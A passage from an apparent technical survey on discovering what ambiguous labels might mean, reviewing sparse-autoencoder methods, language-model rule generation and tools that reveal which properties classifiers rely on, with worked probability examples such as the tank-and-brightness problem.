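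Brown and colleagues also tested the method on hospital measurements, where the label marked a patient as urgent if at least two of five vital signs had crossed a danger threshold. The method recovered four of the five thresholds but missed blood pressure under every selection rule. This was an easy case because each concept depended on a single measurement. No clinician took part, and the researchers scored the proposals against concepts they had defined themselves. An expert who saw the 20 proposals would have had to notice that blood pressure was missing.

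## Can sparse autoencoder features list what the labels might mean?

The concepts in a bottleneck model come from people or from an earlier search. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can supply thousands of candidate concepts without either. It is a small network that rewrites a pretrained model's frozen features as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned without labels. If the dictionary has one entry for tanks and another for brightness, a program can compare every entry with the labels and report both.

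### How an SAE builds its dictionary

Let *x* be the list of numbers that a pretrained model computes for one input. The SAE's encoder turns *x* into *M* activations *z₁, …, z_M*, none of them negative. Its decoder then rebuilds the input as

*x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M*.

Each *dⱼ* is a direction in the model's feature space, and *M* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise

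*|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M)*.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest activations. Researchers hope that each direction left in use stands for one thing in the input. They call *zⱼ* an SAE feature and say it is "on" when it is above zero.

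An SAE's training data determine which concepts get their own direction. Suppose the model represents "tank" and "bright" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a bright tank by their sum. An SAE with a separate entry for each concept needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. A merged "bright tank" entry reconstructs the same sum with one activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous tank pictures would learn the merged entry, which doesn't separate the two concepts. To learn separate entries, it needs broad training data that also include dark tanks and bright fields.

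The entries start out as numbers without names. To describe one, a program collects inputs that activate it strongly and others that don't, and asks a language model what the first group has in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict which new inputs activate the feature, and its accuracy measures how good the description is. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from an SAE trained on news headlines, including "economic inequality" and "cats or cat-related topics". Here the language model only describes what the SAE has already found, although it could also propose concepts directly from the labelled examples.

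### SHIFT: reading what a classifier relies on

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SAE features on a text version of the tank problem. Their training set contained biographies of male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so profession and gender were completely correlated. They trained a linear classifier on the features of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

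Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that the classifier relies on.
2. Have a person read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the language model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

The first step estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss. Rerunning the network for every feature would take too long, so the program calculates the estimate from the slope of the loss, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

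This produced a list of 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages in a general text collection that activated each one most strongly. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They used no further labels. On the balanced set, the results were as follows (a gender figure of 50% means that the classifier's answers carry no information about gender):

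| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 SAE features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, so the ambiguous labels were enough to train a profession classifier once the gender features were removed. Having a person read the features and choose among them worked at least as well as choosing them using balanced labels.

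This is good evidence that a person can resolve a complete correlation by reading a list. But the reader has to sort 67 fragments rather than choose between two candidates marked "profession" and "gender", and the readers in this experiment already knew the two concepts. The list also includes only features that the classifier uses, so if training had ignored profession entirely, no feature for it would have appeared. The labeller would still have seen the features about gender and could have concluded that something was wrong.

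A concept can also be absent because the SAE left it out. In this experiment, the reconstructions missed 1–15% of the variation in the model's activations, and nobody can read the remainder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with a specialised SAE, which found relevant features that the general one had missed. Profession accuracy rose by a further 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster method to find the features. On three language models, the method matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy and left fewer features to read.

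### HypotheSAEs: from labels to worded hypotheses

The HypotheSAEs method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) works directly from the labels, whereas SHIFT needs a trained classifier to examine. HypotheSAEs first trains an SAE on embeddings of the dataset's texts. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers from a pretrained model. The method then fits a regression that predicts the label from the SAE features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The program adjusts this penalty until exactly the chosen number of features, such as 20, have nonzero weights. Finally, a language model proposes three descriptions of each selected feature, and the program keeps the one that best predicts when the feature is active. A typical result is that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

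Movva and colleagues used their method, HypotheSAEs, to generate 20 hypotheses for each of three questions: which headlines attract clicks, which restaurant reviews come with high ratings, and which speeches in Congress come from which party. A language model then marked which held-out texts fit each hypothesis. A hypothesis counted only if it helped to predict the outcome alongside the other 19, at a significance threshold of 0.0025. Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 counted, compared with 24 from the best of three other methods. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the best other method took 15 hours and cost about $70.

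Another of their tests was closer to the labeller's problem because the right answer was known. They labelled Wikipedia articles "yes" if they belonged to any of five topics, and asked for five hypotheses. Two matched a topic exactly and three were near misses, such as New York highways instead of roads across the north-eastern United States. The average overlap between a hypothesis and its topic was an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect. With 15 topics it fell to 0.47. A near miss could still be useful, since a labeller who saw "New York highways" would probably realise what the examples lacked.

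These experiments used 8,800 to 200,000 training examples for the real questions, and no single concept explained all the labels. Several parts of the method would have to change for a small dataset with a complete correlation.

The SAE learns from the labelled texts themselves, so it could merge the two concepts into one entry. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead uses an SAE trained on an outside collection of texts, then applies statistical tests designed for a very large number of candidates.

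The regression is also a poor way to list alternatives. If brightness changes the features five times as much as tanks do, as in the earlier tank probe, this penalised fit gives all the weight to brightness and none to tanks. Scoring each feature separately would report both. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to control for properties that the researcher names. This helps if the data contain exceptions to the correlation between brightness and tanks, but if the two are completely correlated, controlling for brightness leaves nothing for "tank" to explain.

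The descriptions can introduce errors too. Let *S* be the difference between the average label when a property is present and when it is absent, with labels between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that *S* for the description differs from *S* for the feature by at most

*δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of inputs without the property)*.

If a feature fits balanced labels perfectly, its *S* is 1. If its description has 90% precision and recall, *δ* is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the description's *S* is at least 0.8. A description with that score is an excellent predictor of clicks, but it can get one label in ten wrong, and then it no longer counts as a concept hypothesis for a small labelled set.

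### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025 SAEs had a mixed reputation. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which SAEs did not beat simple methods. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, probes on SAE features did no better than probes on the language model's own features. In the other, ordinary probes and plain prompting were better than SAEs at detecting 500 given concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority in response to such results.

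Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. An SAE is at a disadvantage in such tests because its reconstruction contains no more information than the original features, and usually less. But training a probe requires choosing a concept first, whereas an SAE can list concepts nobody has specified. They point to HypotheSAEs and to *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which looked for differences between chatbots and found, for example, that one model put information into tables much more often than another.

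The distinction fits the tank problem. Someone who suspects brightness can test for it with a probe or a few dark pictures. They need an SAE only when they have no concept in mind to test. However, Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question. The concept may be familiar, and the language model may already represent it. Their argument gives no reason to expect an SAE to find a concept that the model lacks.

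They also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has a description, people or a language model can apply the description to the data and see whether it predicts the labels. This check removes bad candidates, but it can't add good ones missing from the list.

### Features that fit by accident

Some entries in a long dictionary will fit a small labelled set by luck. Suppose there are 16,384 independent features, each of them on for a random half of all inputs. The chance that a given feature matches ten labels is 1/2¹⁰, and the chance that it exactly inverts them is the same. The expected number that do one or the other is

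*2 × 16,384 / 2¹⁰ = 32*.

For 20 labels, the expected number of accidental matches is 2 × 16,384 / 2²⁰, or about 0.03. Each extra label halves this number, so with only 15 labels it would be 1. If the program could also choose a threshold for each feature, as with the single-feature probes discussed earlier, the expected number for 20 labels would be about 0.6.

Real SAE features are off most of the time, which usually makes accidental matches less likely. If a feature is on for 1% of inputs, the chance that it is on for ten given positive examples and off for ten negative ones is about 10⁻²⁰. But with two positive examples and 18 negative ones, we would expect about 1.4 of the 16,384 features to match by chance. A labeller who provides very few positive examples should therefore expect some accidental candidates.

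Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called *knockoffs* to this problem. For each feature, a program generates a fake copy, or knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but they are generated without looking at the labels. A penalised regression then predicts the labels from the originals and copies together. The score of feature *j* is

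*Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|*.

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of scores below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless features have scores above *t*. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, the program chooses the smallest *t* for which

*(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q*.

Enkhbayar tested the method on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The test used the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features, and the method selected 129 of them at a *q* of 10%. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested features carry no information about sentiment. That is too strong, because a feature can carry some information about sentiment and still miss the threshold.

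Knockoffs are poorly suited to a small labelled set. This version needs more examples than features, and it generates the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor match for SAE features because their values are mostly exactly zero. The "1 +" in the formula also means that the method must select at least ten features to reach a *q* of 10%, so if only "tank" and "bright" fitted the labels, it would return nothing.

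It also doesn't address concept ambiguity, because a gender feature is statistically a true discovery whenever gender helps to predict the label. If two features always rise and fall together, each can be predicted from the other, so their copies have to be almost identical to the originals and neither feature can beat its copy. In Enkhbayar's construction, one such pair is enough to stop any feature in the test from beating its copy.

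### Why the intended concept might not appear

Critics have often observed that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a core set of features nonetheless stays the same across seeds. They assume that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active at once. They prove that, if so, and with a suitable limit on the number of active features, larger SAEs recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common in the training data.

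The theory predicts that features in small SAEs will persist in larger ones, and many do. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE trained, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different kinds of data shared 26–59% of their features, while the main directions of variation in the data usually had no matches. These results are fairly reassuring for common concepts but less so for rare ones, which the theory predicts a limited dictionary will leave out. Combining the lists from several SAEs could improve coverage.

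Critics also point to *splitting*, where several narrow features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a small one. If "tank" splits into "tank from the front" and "tank from the side", neither matches all the tank labels. A program could search for pairs where "either of these two" fits the labels, but 16,384 features make 134 million pairs. With ten positive and ten negative labels and features that are on half the time, about seven such pairs would fit by chance. According to the 2026 theory, broad features that disappear as an SAE grows should return when it grows further. In its tests on three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, recovery at every level was best in SAEs with 65,000 or more features, and some broad features did disappear and return.

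In *absorption*, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, explain that a "math" feature may stay off when a more specific "algebra" feature is on, because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at once. They tested more generally whether features miss examples of their own concept. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote ten similar ones, and the feature's *sensitivity* was the share of these that activated it. Of 1,347 features with very good descriptions, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less. Human judges found 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from ones that did activate the feature, close to the 83% for genuine examples. The problem may be more common than this, since the test excluded most features in the largest SAEs, including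 the rare ones.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of rare features in TopK SAEs that stay active when a text is paraphrased. Raising the number of features allowed per input from 32 to 128 lowered this share from 64.5% to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. A rare feature's score is often just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording lets a competing feature take its place. Training the SAE to keep the original features ranked above these competitors raised the share by 8.8 percentage points.

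Gaps like these matter a lot when a program requires exact agreement with the labels. If a feature detects 60% of its concept's examples, and its misses are independent, the chance that it is on for all ten positive examples is about 0.6%. If the program instead accepts up to three mismatches in 20 labels, the expected number of accidental matches in the earlier calculation with balanced features rises from 0.03 to about 42. A person could still read 42 descriptions, or a language model could compare each one with the 20 labels. It therefore seems better to allow mismatches when using SAE features to propose candidates, and to require exact agreement only from the worded descriptions.

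### Random baselines and images

A more basic objection is that a dictionary can look meaningful without having learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

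Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions of features predict their activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a given concept by chance.

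The strongest of these baselines is only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from where they started. That is enough to give a direction a correlation of 0.6 with a target it was originally perpendicular to. When the directions could not move, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one kind of SAE, though concept detection held up. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. A feature that started out random is still useful for listing candidate concepts if it picks out tanks in new pictures. But the results mean that a plausible description of a feature is weak evidence that the model itself uses the concept.

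Most of this evidence comes from text. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the description test to images. A model captioned each patch of a picture, and a language model was given the captions and the feature's activations for five pictures. The language model inferred a concept from these and used it to predict the feature's activations on other pictures. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Across three image datasets and three pretrained models, the usual measures of SAE quality correlated neither with this score nor with one another. A labeller therefore can't rely on reconstruction error or sparsity to choose a vision SAE that gives readable candidates. The captions may also leave out the property that matters. For example, a caption of a patch of sky might not mention how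 bright it is.

### Individual neurons as another inventory

An SAE is useful only if the model's own units are hard to interpret. For years the standard view was that a *neuron*, a single unit in the network, mixes unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with neurons in 2024 but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

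Two reports challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The earlier failure is weak evidence against these reports because it involved a very small model, and because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including coordinates that don't belong to a separate processing unit.

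Neurons and SAE features are two concept inventories from the same pretrained model. Goodman's problem of vocabulary arises again here, since a concept that takes one entry in one inventory may take many in the other. Neurons come with the model, so everyone who examines it gets the same list, whereas SAE features vary between SAE training runs. But the number of neurons is fixed, and a concept spread across hundreds of them has no single entry. A labeller could search both inventories. If they are the same size, this doubles the expected number of accidental matches, and one more label would bring it back to its original level.

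## Can language models put the alternatives into words?

An SAE finds a direction, and a language model then describes it. A program can instead give the labelled examples to a language model, ask it for rules in words, and check each rule against the labels. Other methods start from a trained classifier and use a language model or a VLM to name the properties the classifier relies on.

These methods answer different questions, and the answers can differ even for one small dataset:

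| Question | Answer for the tank pictures | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules do the data permit? | "tank", "bright" and two combinations of them | Check each rule against the labels |
| Which properties does the classifier use? | Perhaps only brightness | Change one property of a picture and see whether the answer changes |
| What did the labeller mean? | "tank" | Ask the labeller |

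### Rules weighted by Bayes' rule

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used language models to imitate how people learn a concept from a few examples. One test was the number game, in which a player sees some numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers belong to it. The method has five steps:

1. A language model receives the numbers and proposes rules in English, such as "the number is a power of 2".
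2. A language model translates each rule into a short program.
3. The program runs on every number from 1 to 100, which gives the members of the concept.
4. Each rule gets a weight, which is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the examples.
5. The probability that a new number belongs is the share of the total weight held by rules that include it.

The fourth step depends on how many numbers a rule covers. If the examples are random draws from a concept with *n* members, each of them had a probability of 1/*n*. Take the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two from 2 to 64" covers 6 numbers, and "even numbers up to 100" covers 50. The examples therefore favour the powers of two by

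*(1/6)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = (50/6)⁴*,

or about 4,800 to 1, before the priors come in. After the number 16 alone, the ratio is only 8.3 to 1. (Ellis's formula also allows a small chance that an example is just a random number from 1 to 100, so one stray example lowers a rule's weight without eliminating it.)

Here the examples are assumed to be drawn independently and at random from the concept itself, so which examples appear can change the odds between two rules that both fit them. If the concept were "even numbers", four such draws would be unlikely to all be powers of two. If someone had instead picked four numbers without regard to the concept and then labelled them, the earlier result would hold. The labels couldn't change the odds between the two rules, and the ratio would be 1.

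The assumption of random draws matters a lot for the tank pictures. Suppose the labeller draws ten positive examples, all bright pictures of tanks, from an archive where 1% of pictures show a tank and half are bright, whether or not they show a tank. "Bright" covers 50 times as many pictures as "tank", so the ten examples favour "tank" over "bright" by 50¹⁰ to 1. But "tank and bright" covers half as many pictures as "tank", so the examples favour it over "tank" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. This reasoning is sound if the draws are independent, since ten random tank pictures would rarely all be bright. But if all ten were taken on one sunny afternoon, their brightness is a single coincidence and the factor should be 2. Small datasets often come from a single source, so a program that assumes random draws can be very confident in a rule that is too narrow.

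Ellis tried two priors. The simpler was the probability that a small language model gave to the wording of the rule. The other was a linear layer on a sentence embedding, fitted to people's judgments. With 50 to 100 proposals, the simple prior predicted the average ratings of eight players fairly well, and the fitted prior predicted them very closely. An earlier model of the game had considered over 5,000 hypotheses. Predictions were poor when the language model proposed rules without seeing the numbers. As Goodman would have expected, they also got much worse when the rules were written in Python instead of English, even with a fitted prior.

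A second test was closer to the labeller's problem because it used both positive and negative examples. People learned rules about groups of shapes that varied in size, colour and form. The shapes were not drawn from the concept, so the method gave narrow rules no extra weight. With 100 proposals for each group of shapes, the method explained 81% of the variance in people's answers. In one case the correct rule was "the largest object, if it is also blue", but people seemed to have learned "the largest blue object". The method produced the same wrong rule in words, so a teacher could have seen what the examples lacked.

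Ellis also compared the method with a search over logical formulas built from 28 hand-picked components. Those formulas could not express "has the most common colour in the group", which people learned easily and the language-based method learned after two groups. A language model's concept inventory is much broader than a formal vocabulary designed in advance. These concepts were all symbolic, though. A program can't directly apply the rule "contains a tank" to a photograph, so a VLM has to judge each picture, and it can be wrong.

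### Why the same rule keeps coming back

Asking a model the same question many times can produce a list of rules, but the most likely rule will keep coming up because each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. If a model proposes "tank" in 1% of its answers, there is a 72% chance that none of 32 answers will include it.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) measured this repetition in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, using puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms lists of numbers. They had GPT-4o-mini write each proposed rule as a program, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. On the puzzles the model failed, 32 answers contained only 7.89 different programs on average.

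A common way to get more varied answers is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. This increased variety at first, but accuracy stopped improving above a temperature of 1. At the highest settings, many answers contained no usable program. Excluding the least likely words fixed that, but then raising the temperature no longer added variety.

Lee and colleagues got better results by asking the model for concepts before rules. In a single answer, the model lists elementary concepts that might be involved, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting". It rarely repeats itself, because the earlier items are part of the text it is continuing. They then use each concept as a hint in a separate request for a rule. For the tank pictures, the list might include "objects", "lighting", "season" and "camera angle", and a request with the hint "lighting"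 would probably produce "bright".

Some of their results, averaged over four sets of puzzles with eight rules per puzzle, were as follows:

| | Different rules | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated question | 4.21 | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, concepts first | 4.58 | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, repeated question | 4.58 | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, concepts first | 5.58 | 44.6% |

When the models proposed only one rule, listing concepts first gave no consistent benefit, so the gains came mostly from variety rather than better reasoning. With 32 rules from GPT-4o-mini, the best arrangement was two rules for each of 16 concepts, which solved 52.0% of puzzles, compared with 45.4% for asking the same question repeatedly. More than 500 ordinary answers had failed to solve two hard puzzles, but 64 rules with hints solved both. Ellis had also found that asking for ten rules in one list gave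 more variety than asking for one rule repeatedly.

Current models would solve far more of the puzzles than these older ones. But the repetition comes from independent sampling, so it can affect any model that strongly favours one answer. The experiments also score models on finding one correct rule, whereas a labeller needs several rules that all fit the examples. The counts of different rules include some that contradict the examples. The experiments also don't establish how much the proposed rules depend on the examples and how much on the model's existing tendencies.

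### Naming a classifier's mistakes

If a classifier already exists, its errors are a natural place to look for the property it relies on. Bias-to-Text, the method that Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, needs the classifier, a labelled validation set, a captioning model and CLIP. For each class, a program captions the pictures that the classifier got wrong and extracts the common keywords. Each keyword *a* then gets the score

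*average similarity of a to the wrong pictures − average similarity of a to the correct ones*,

where CLIP supplies the similarities. For waterbirds, the word "bird" scores about zero because it fits both groups equally well, while "bamboo" scores 2.85.

The keywords describe the exceptions, so they name the opposite of what the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier that associates blond hair with women produces the keyword "man". On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" appeared for pictures of ants that CLIP had labelled as bees.

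Kim and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect real weaknesses. Across the waterbird keywords, a keyword's score correlated at −0.95 with accuracy on the pictures that matched it. They also used the keywords to sort the training pictures into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA, about the same as with groups labelled by people.

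Bias-to-Text can't help if every tank in the validation set is bright, because the classifier then makes no mistakes to caption.

CUBIC, from Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), needs no mistakes. It examines a linear probe trained on CLIP's image features, and makes use of the fact that CLIP represents text in the same space:

1. Collect candidate phrases from a large set of image captions, about 160,000 in all.
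2. Choose a general word that fits every picture, such as "person" for a set of portraits.
3. For each phrase, compute how the text vector moves when the phrase joins the general word, for instance from "person" to "person, eyeglasses".
4. Take the cosine of the angle between this shift and the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary.

A cosine near 1 means the phrase pushes the probe strongly towards the positive class, and one near −1 means a strong push towards the negative class. CLIP's text and image vectors occupy somewhat different regions of the space, but the subtraction would cancel a constant offset between them.

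In the earlier tank probe, the weights were 1/26 for tank and 5/26 for brightness. If "tank" and "bright" each shift the text vector along their own axis, their cosines with the probe's weight vector are 1/√26 ≈ 0.20 and 5/√26 ≈ 0.98. The method would reveal the probe's reliance on brightness without any pictures of dark tanks. "Tank" would also get a positive score, but with 160,000 phrases it could easily rank below hundreds of phrases about light.

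Méndez and colleagues built training sets in which a known property went with the label to varying degrees, including complete correlation. They then checked whether the property that swayed the classifier most was at or near the top of the list:

| | Waterbirds, first / in top five | CelebA, first / in top five |
|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 29.2% / 70.8% | 21.3% / 37.3% |
| Bias-to-Text | 33.3% / 62.5% | 4.4% / 14.5% |

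CUBIC did clearly better on faces, but its top five phrases still missed the most influential property more than half the time. It is more reliable for comparing classifiers on a property someone already suspects. Across probes trained on different versions of Waterbirds, CUBIC's score for a water background had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the background's measured influence.

### Testing the explanation by experiment

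A high score doesn't prove that a classifier uses a property, since the property may only be associated with something else the classifier uses. An experiment can settle this by changing the property while keeping the rest of the input as similar as possible.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automated such experiments for image models. The agent is a language model that can write code, generate and edit pictures, and obtain the classifier's score for any picture. It needs the classifier and the name of the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, but no labelled dataset. After some trials, the agent proposes an explanation, such as "vases score higher when they contain flowers". A separate call to a language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the explanation is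 true and ten that should score low. If the scores don't separate as expected, the agent revises the explanation and starts another round, up to ten rounds.

To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers that each gave a lower score unless a chosen property was present. The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better over successive rounds. When the property strongly affected the score, a language model given the right answer chose the agent's explanation over those of three simpler methods in about 60% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

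Ten further classifiers depended on two properties. The agent found both properties in four cases out of five when both had to be present, but in only one out of five when either was enough. For a classifier that gave higher scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, its answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops once it finds one of the properties. This is a serious weakness for listing alternatives, because a labeller needs the second explanation even when the first predicts the scores well.

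Generating pictures is still very useful here, because a program can fill the two empty cells of the tank table without waiting for someone to photograph a dark tank. But image generators have correlations of their own. The one Li and colleagues used nearly always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, which makes it harder to test whether a tie detector relies on men. When they deliberately varied this bias, the agent still found the right property each time, although it needed more rounds when the generator's bias matched the classifier's. They also used real photographs to check five explanations of how existing models behave. YOLOv8, an object detector, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 in pictures that fitted the explanation "on a crosswalk" and 0.07 in pictures that didn't. The difference was much smaller for CLIP's recognition of teachers, which scored 0.25 with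 a classroom and 0.23 without one.

UNMASK, from Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), does something similar for text and distinguishes more explicitly between patterns in the data and patterns the classifier uses. A language model searches unlabelled training examples for surface patterns and writes each as a small program that returns true or false. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the dataset. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the method counts the pattern as one the classifier uses. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their correct label.

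Ten patterns in the sentence pairs of MultiNLI passed the filter. BERT, a language model trained on this dataset, used nine of them, and the similar model RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although this pattern raised the odds of one label tenfold and so could have served as a shortcut.

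On film reviews, the filter found many words that predict whether a review is positive, but the experiments found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns they could test. The classifier may still have relied on the words of the reviews. The rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably replaced one positive word with another, and the classifier's answer stayed the same.

UNMASK would work poorly when a pattern is completely correlated with a label. Before the rewriting stage, it checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that have the pattern but a different label, and complete correlation leaves no such examples. An optional filter also discards patterns that cover nearly all of a class, because they probably define it. This filter would remove "bright" from the list for the tank pictures. A labeller could skip both checks and go straight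 to the rewrites.

### Checking the words themselves

A candidate concept put into words can also mislead if the pretrained model uses the phrase differently from people. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) designed *SPELUNKA* to find such unexpected associations. Given a query, a VLM ranks a set of unlabelled pictures by how well they match it. A captioning model describes every picture, and a language model extracts the things each caption mentions. *SPELUNKA* then compares how often each thing appears in the top-ranked pictures with how often it appears in the whole set.

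The captions don't have to be accurate. Suppose the captioner mentions smiles in a share *α* of the pictures that contain them and a share *β* of those that don't. If the true share of pictures with smiles is *p*, the observed share is *β + (α − β)p*, so the difference between the two sets is

*observed difference = (α − β) × true difference*.

With *α* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.1, a true excess of 20 percentage points appears as 10. The sign is correct as long as *α* is greater than *β*. These results assume that the captioner is equally reliable on both sets, which may not be true if, say, the top-ranked pictures are mostly close-ups, where smiles are easier to see.

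One model tended to rank photographs of smiling faces highly for the query "good". Asian women's share of its top results for "person" was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the dataset. Parent and colleagues could check 15 associations on a second set of faces, and 14 had the same direction. They also used 16 of the extracted terms to predict which pictures the model would rank in the top 5%. The average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

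Suppose "a photo of a tank" is on the labeller's list of candidates. SPELUNKA could show whether the pictures that best match the phrase are unusually bright. If they are, choosing "tank" would bring back part of the confusion that the list was supposed to remove. The comparison shows only an association, so an experiment with edited pictures would still be needed to test whether brightness itself affects the ranking.

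### Knowing what the labeller meant

Most methods that examine a classifier assume the labeller's meaning is known. Li and colleagues tell their agent which object the classifier should recognise. CUBIC scores its phrases, removes those related to the intended property, such as "sunglasses" when the classifier should detect eyeglasses, and reports the rest as possible biases. UNMASK's language model looks for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, which requires knowing the task.

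This method works for a labeller who can say "I meant tanks" and wants to know whether a model also learned something else from the pictures. A program that has only the examples would have to leave out the filter and show both "tank" and "bright".

Ellis's fitted prior comes closest to estimating what a person meant, because it reflects which rules people tend to infer from examples. It could reasonably be used to list the likelier candidates first. But it describes the average person, and a labeller with an unusual purpose may have meant something further down the list, or something there is no word for.

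## Do the generated hypotheses come from the examples or from the model?

A language model might propose "tank" because it compared the labelled pictures, or because it learned in pretraining that people who label photographs of tanks usually mean tanks. The list of hypotheses would look the same either way. The difference matters when the labeller meant an unusual concept, because a model that relies on its prior may never propose it.

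Researchers have tried to separate the two sources by removing the examples, reversing their labels, or changing only some of them.

### Taking the examples away

In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for hypotheses about five tasks. Three were to recognise unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts and genuine hotel reviews. The other two were to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and to predict when a vision-language model would be wrong about whether an object is in a picture. A typical hypothesis was that comments containing personal attacks are more likely to be unhealthy. A language model then used each hypothesis to classify new cases, half of them positive.

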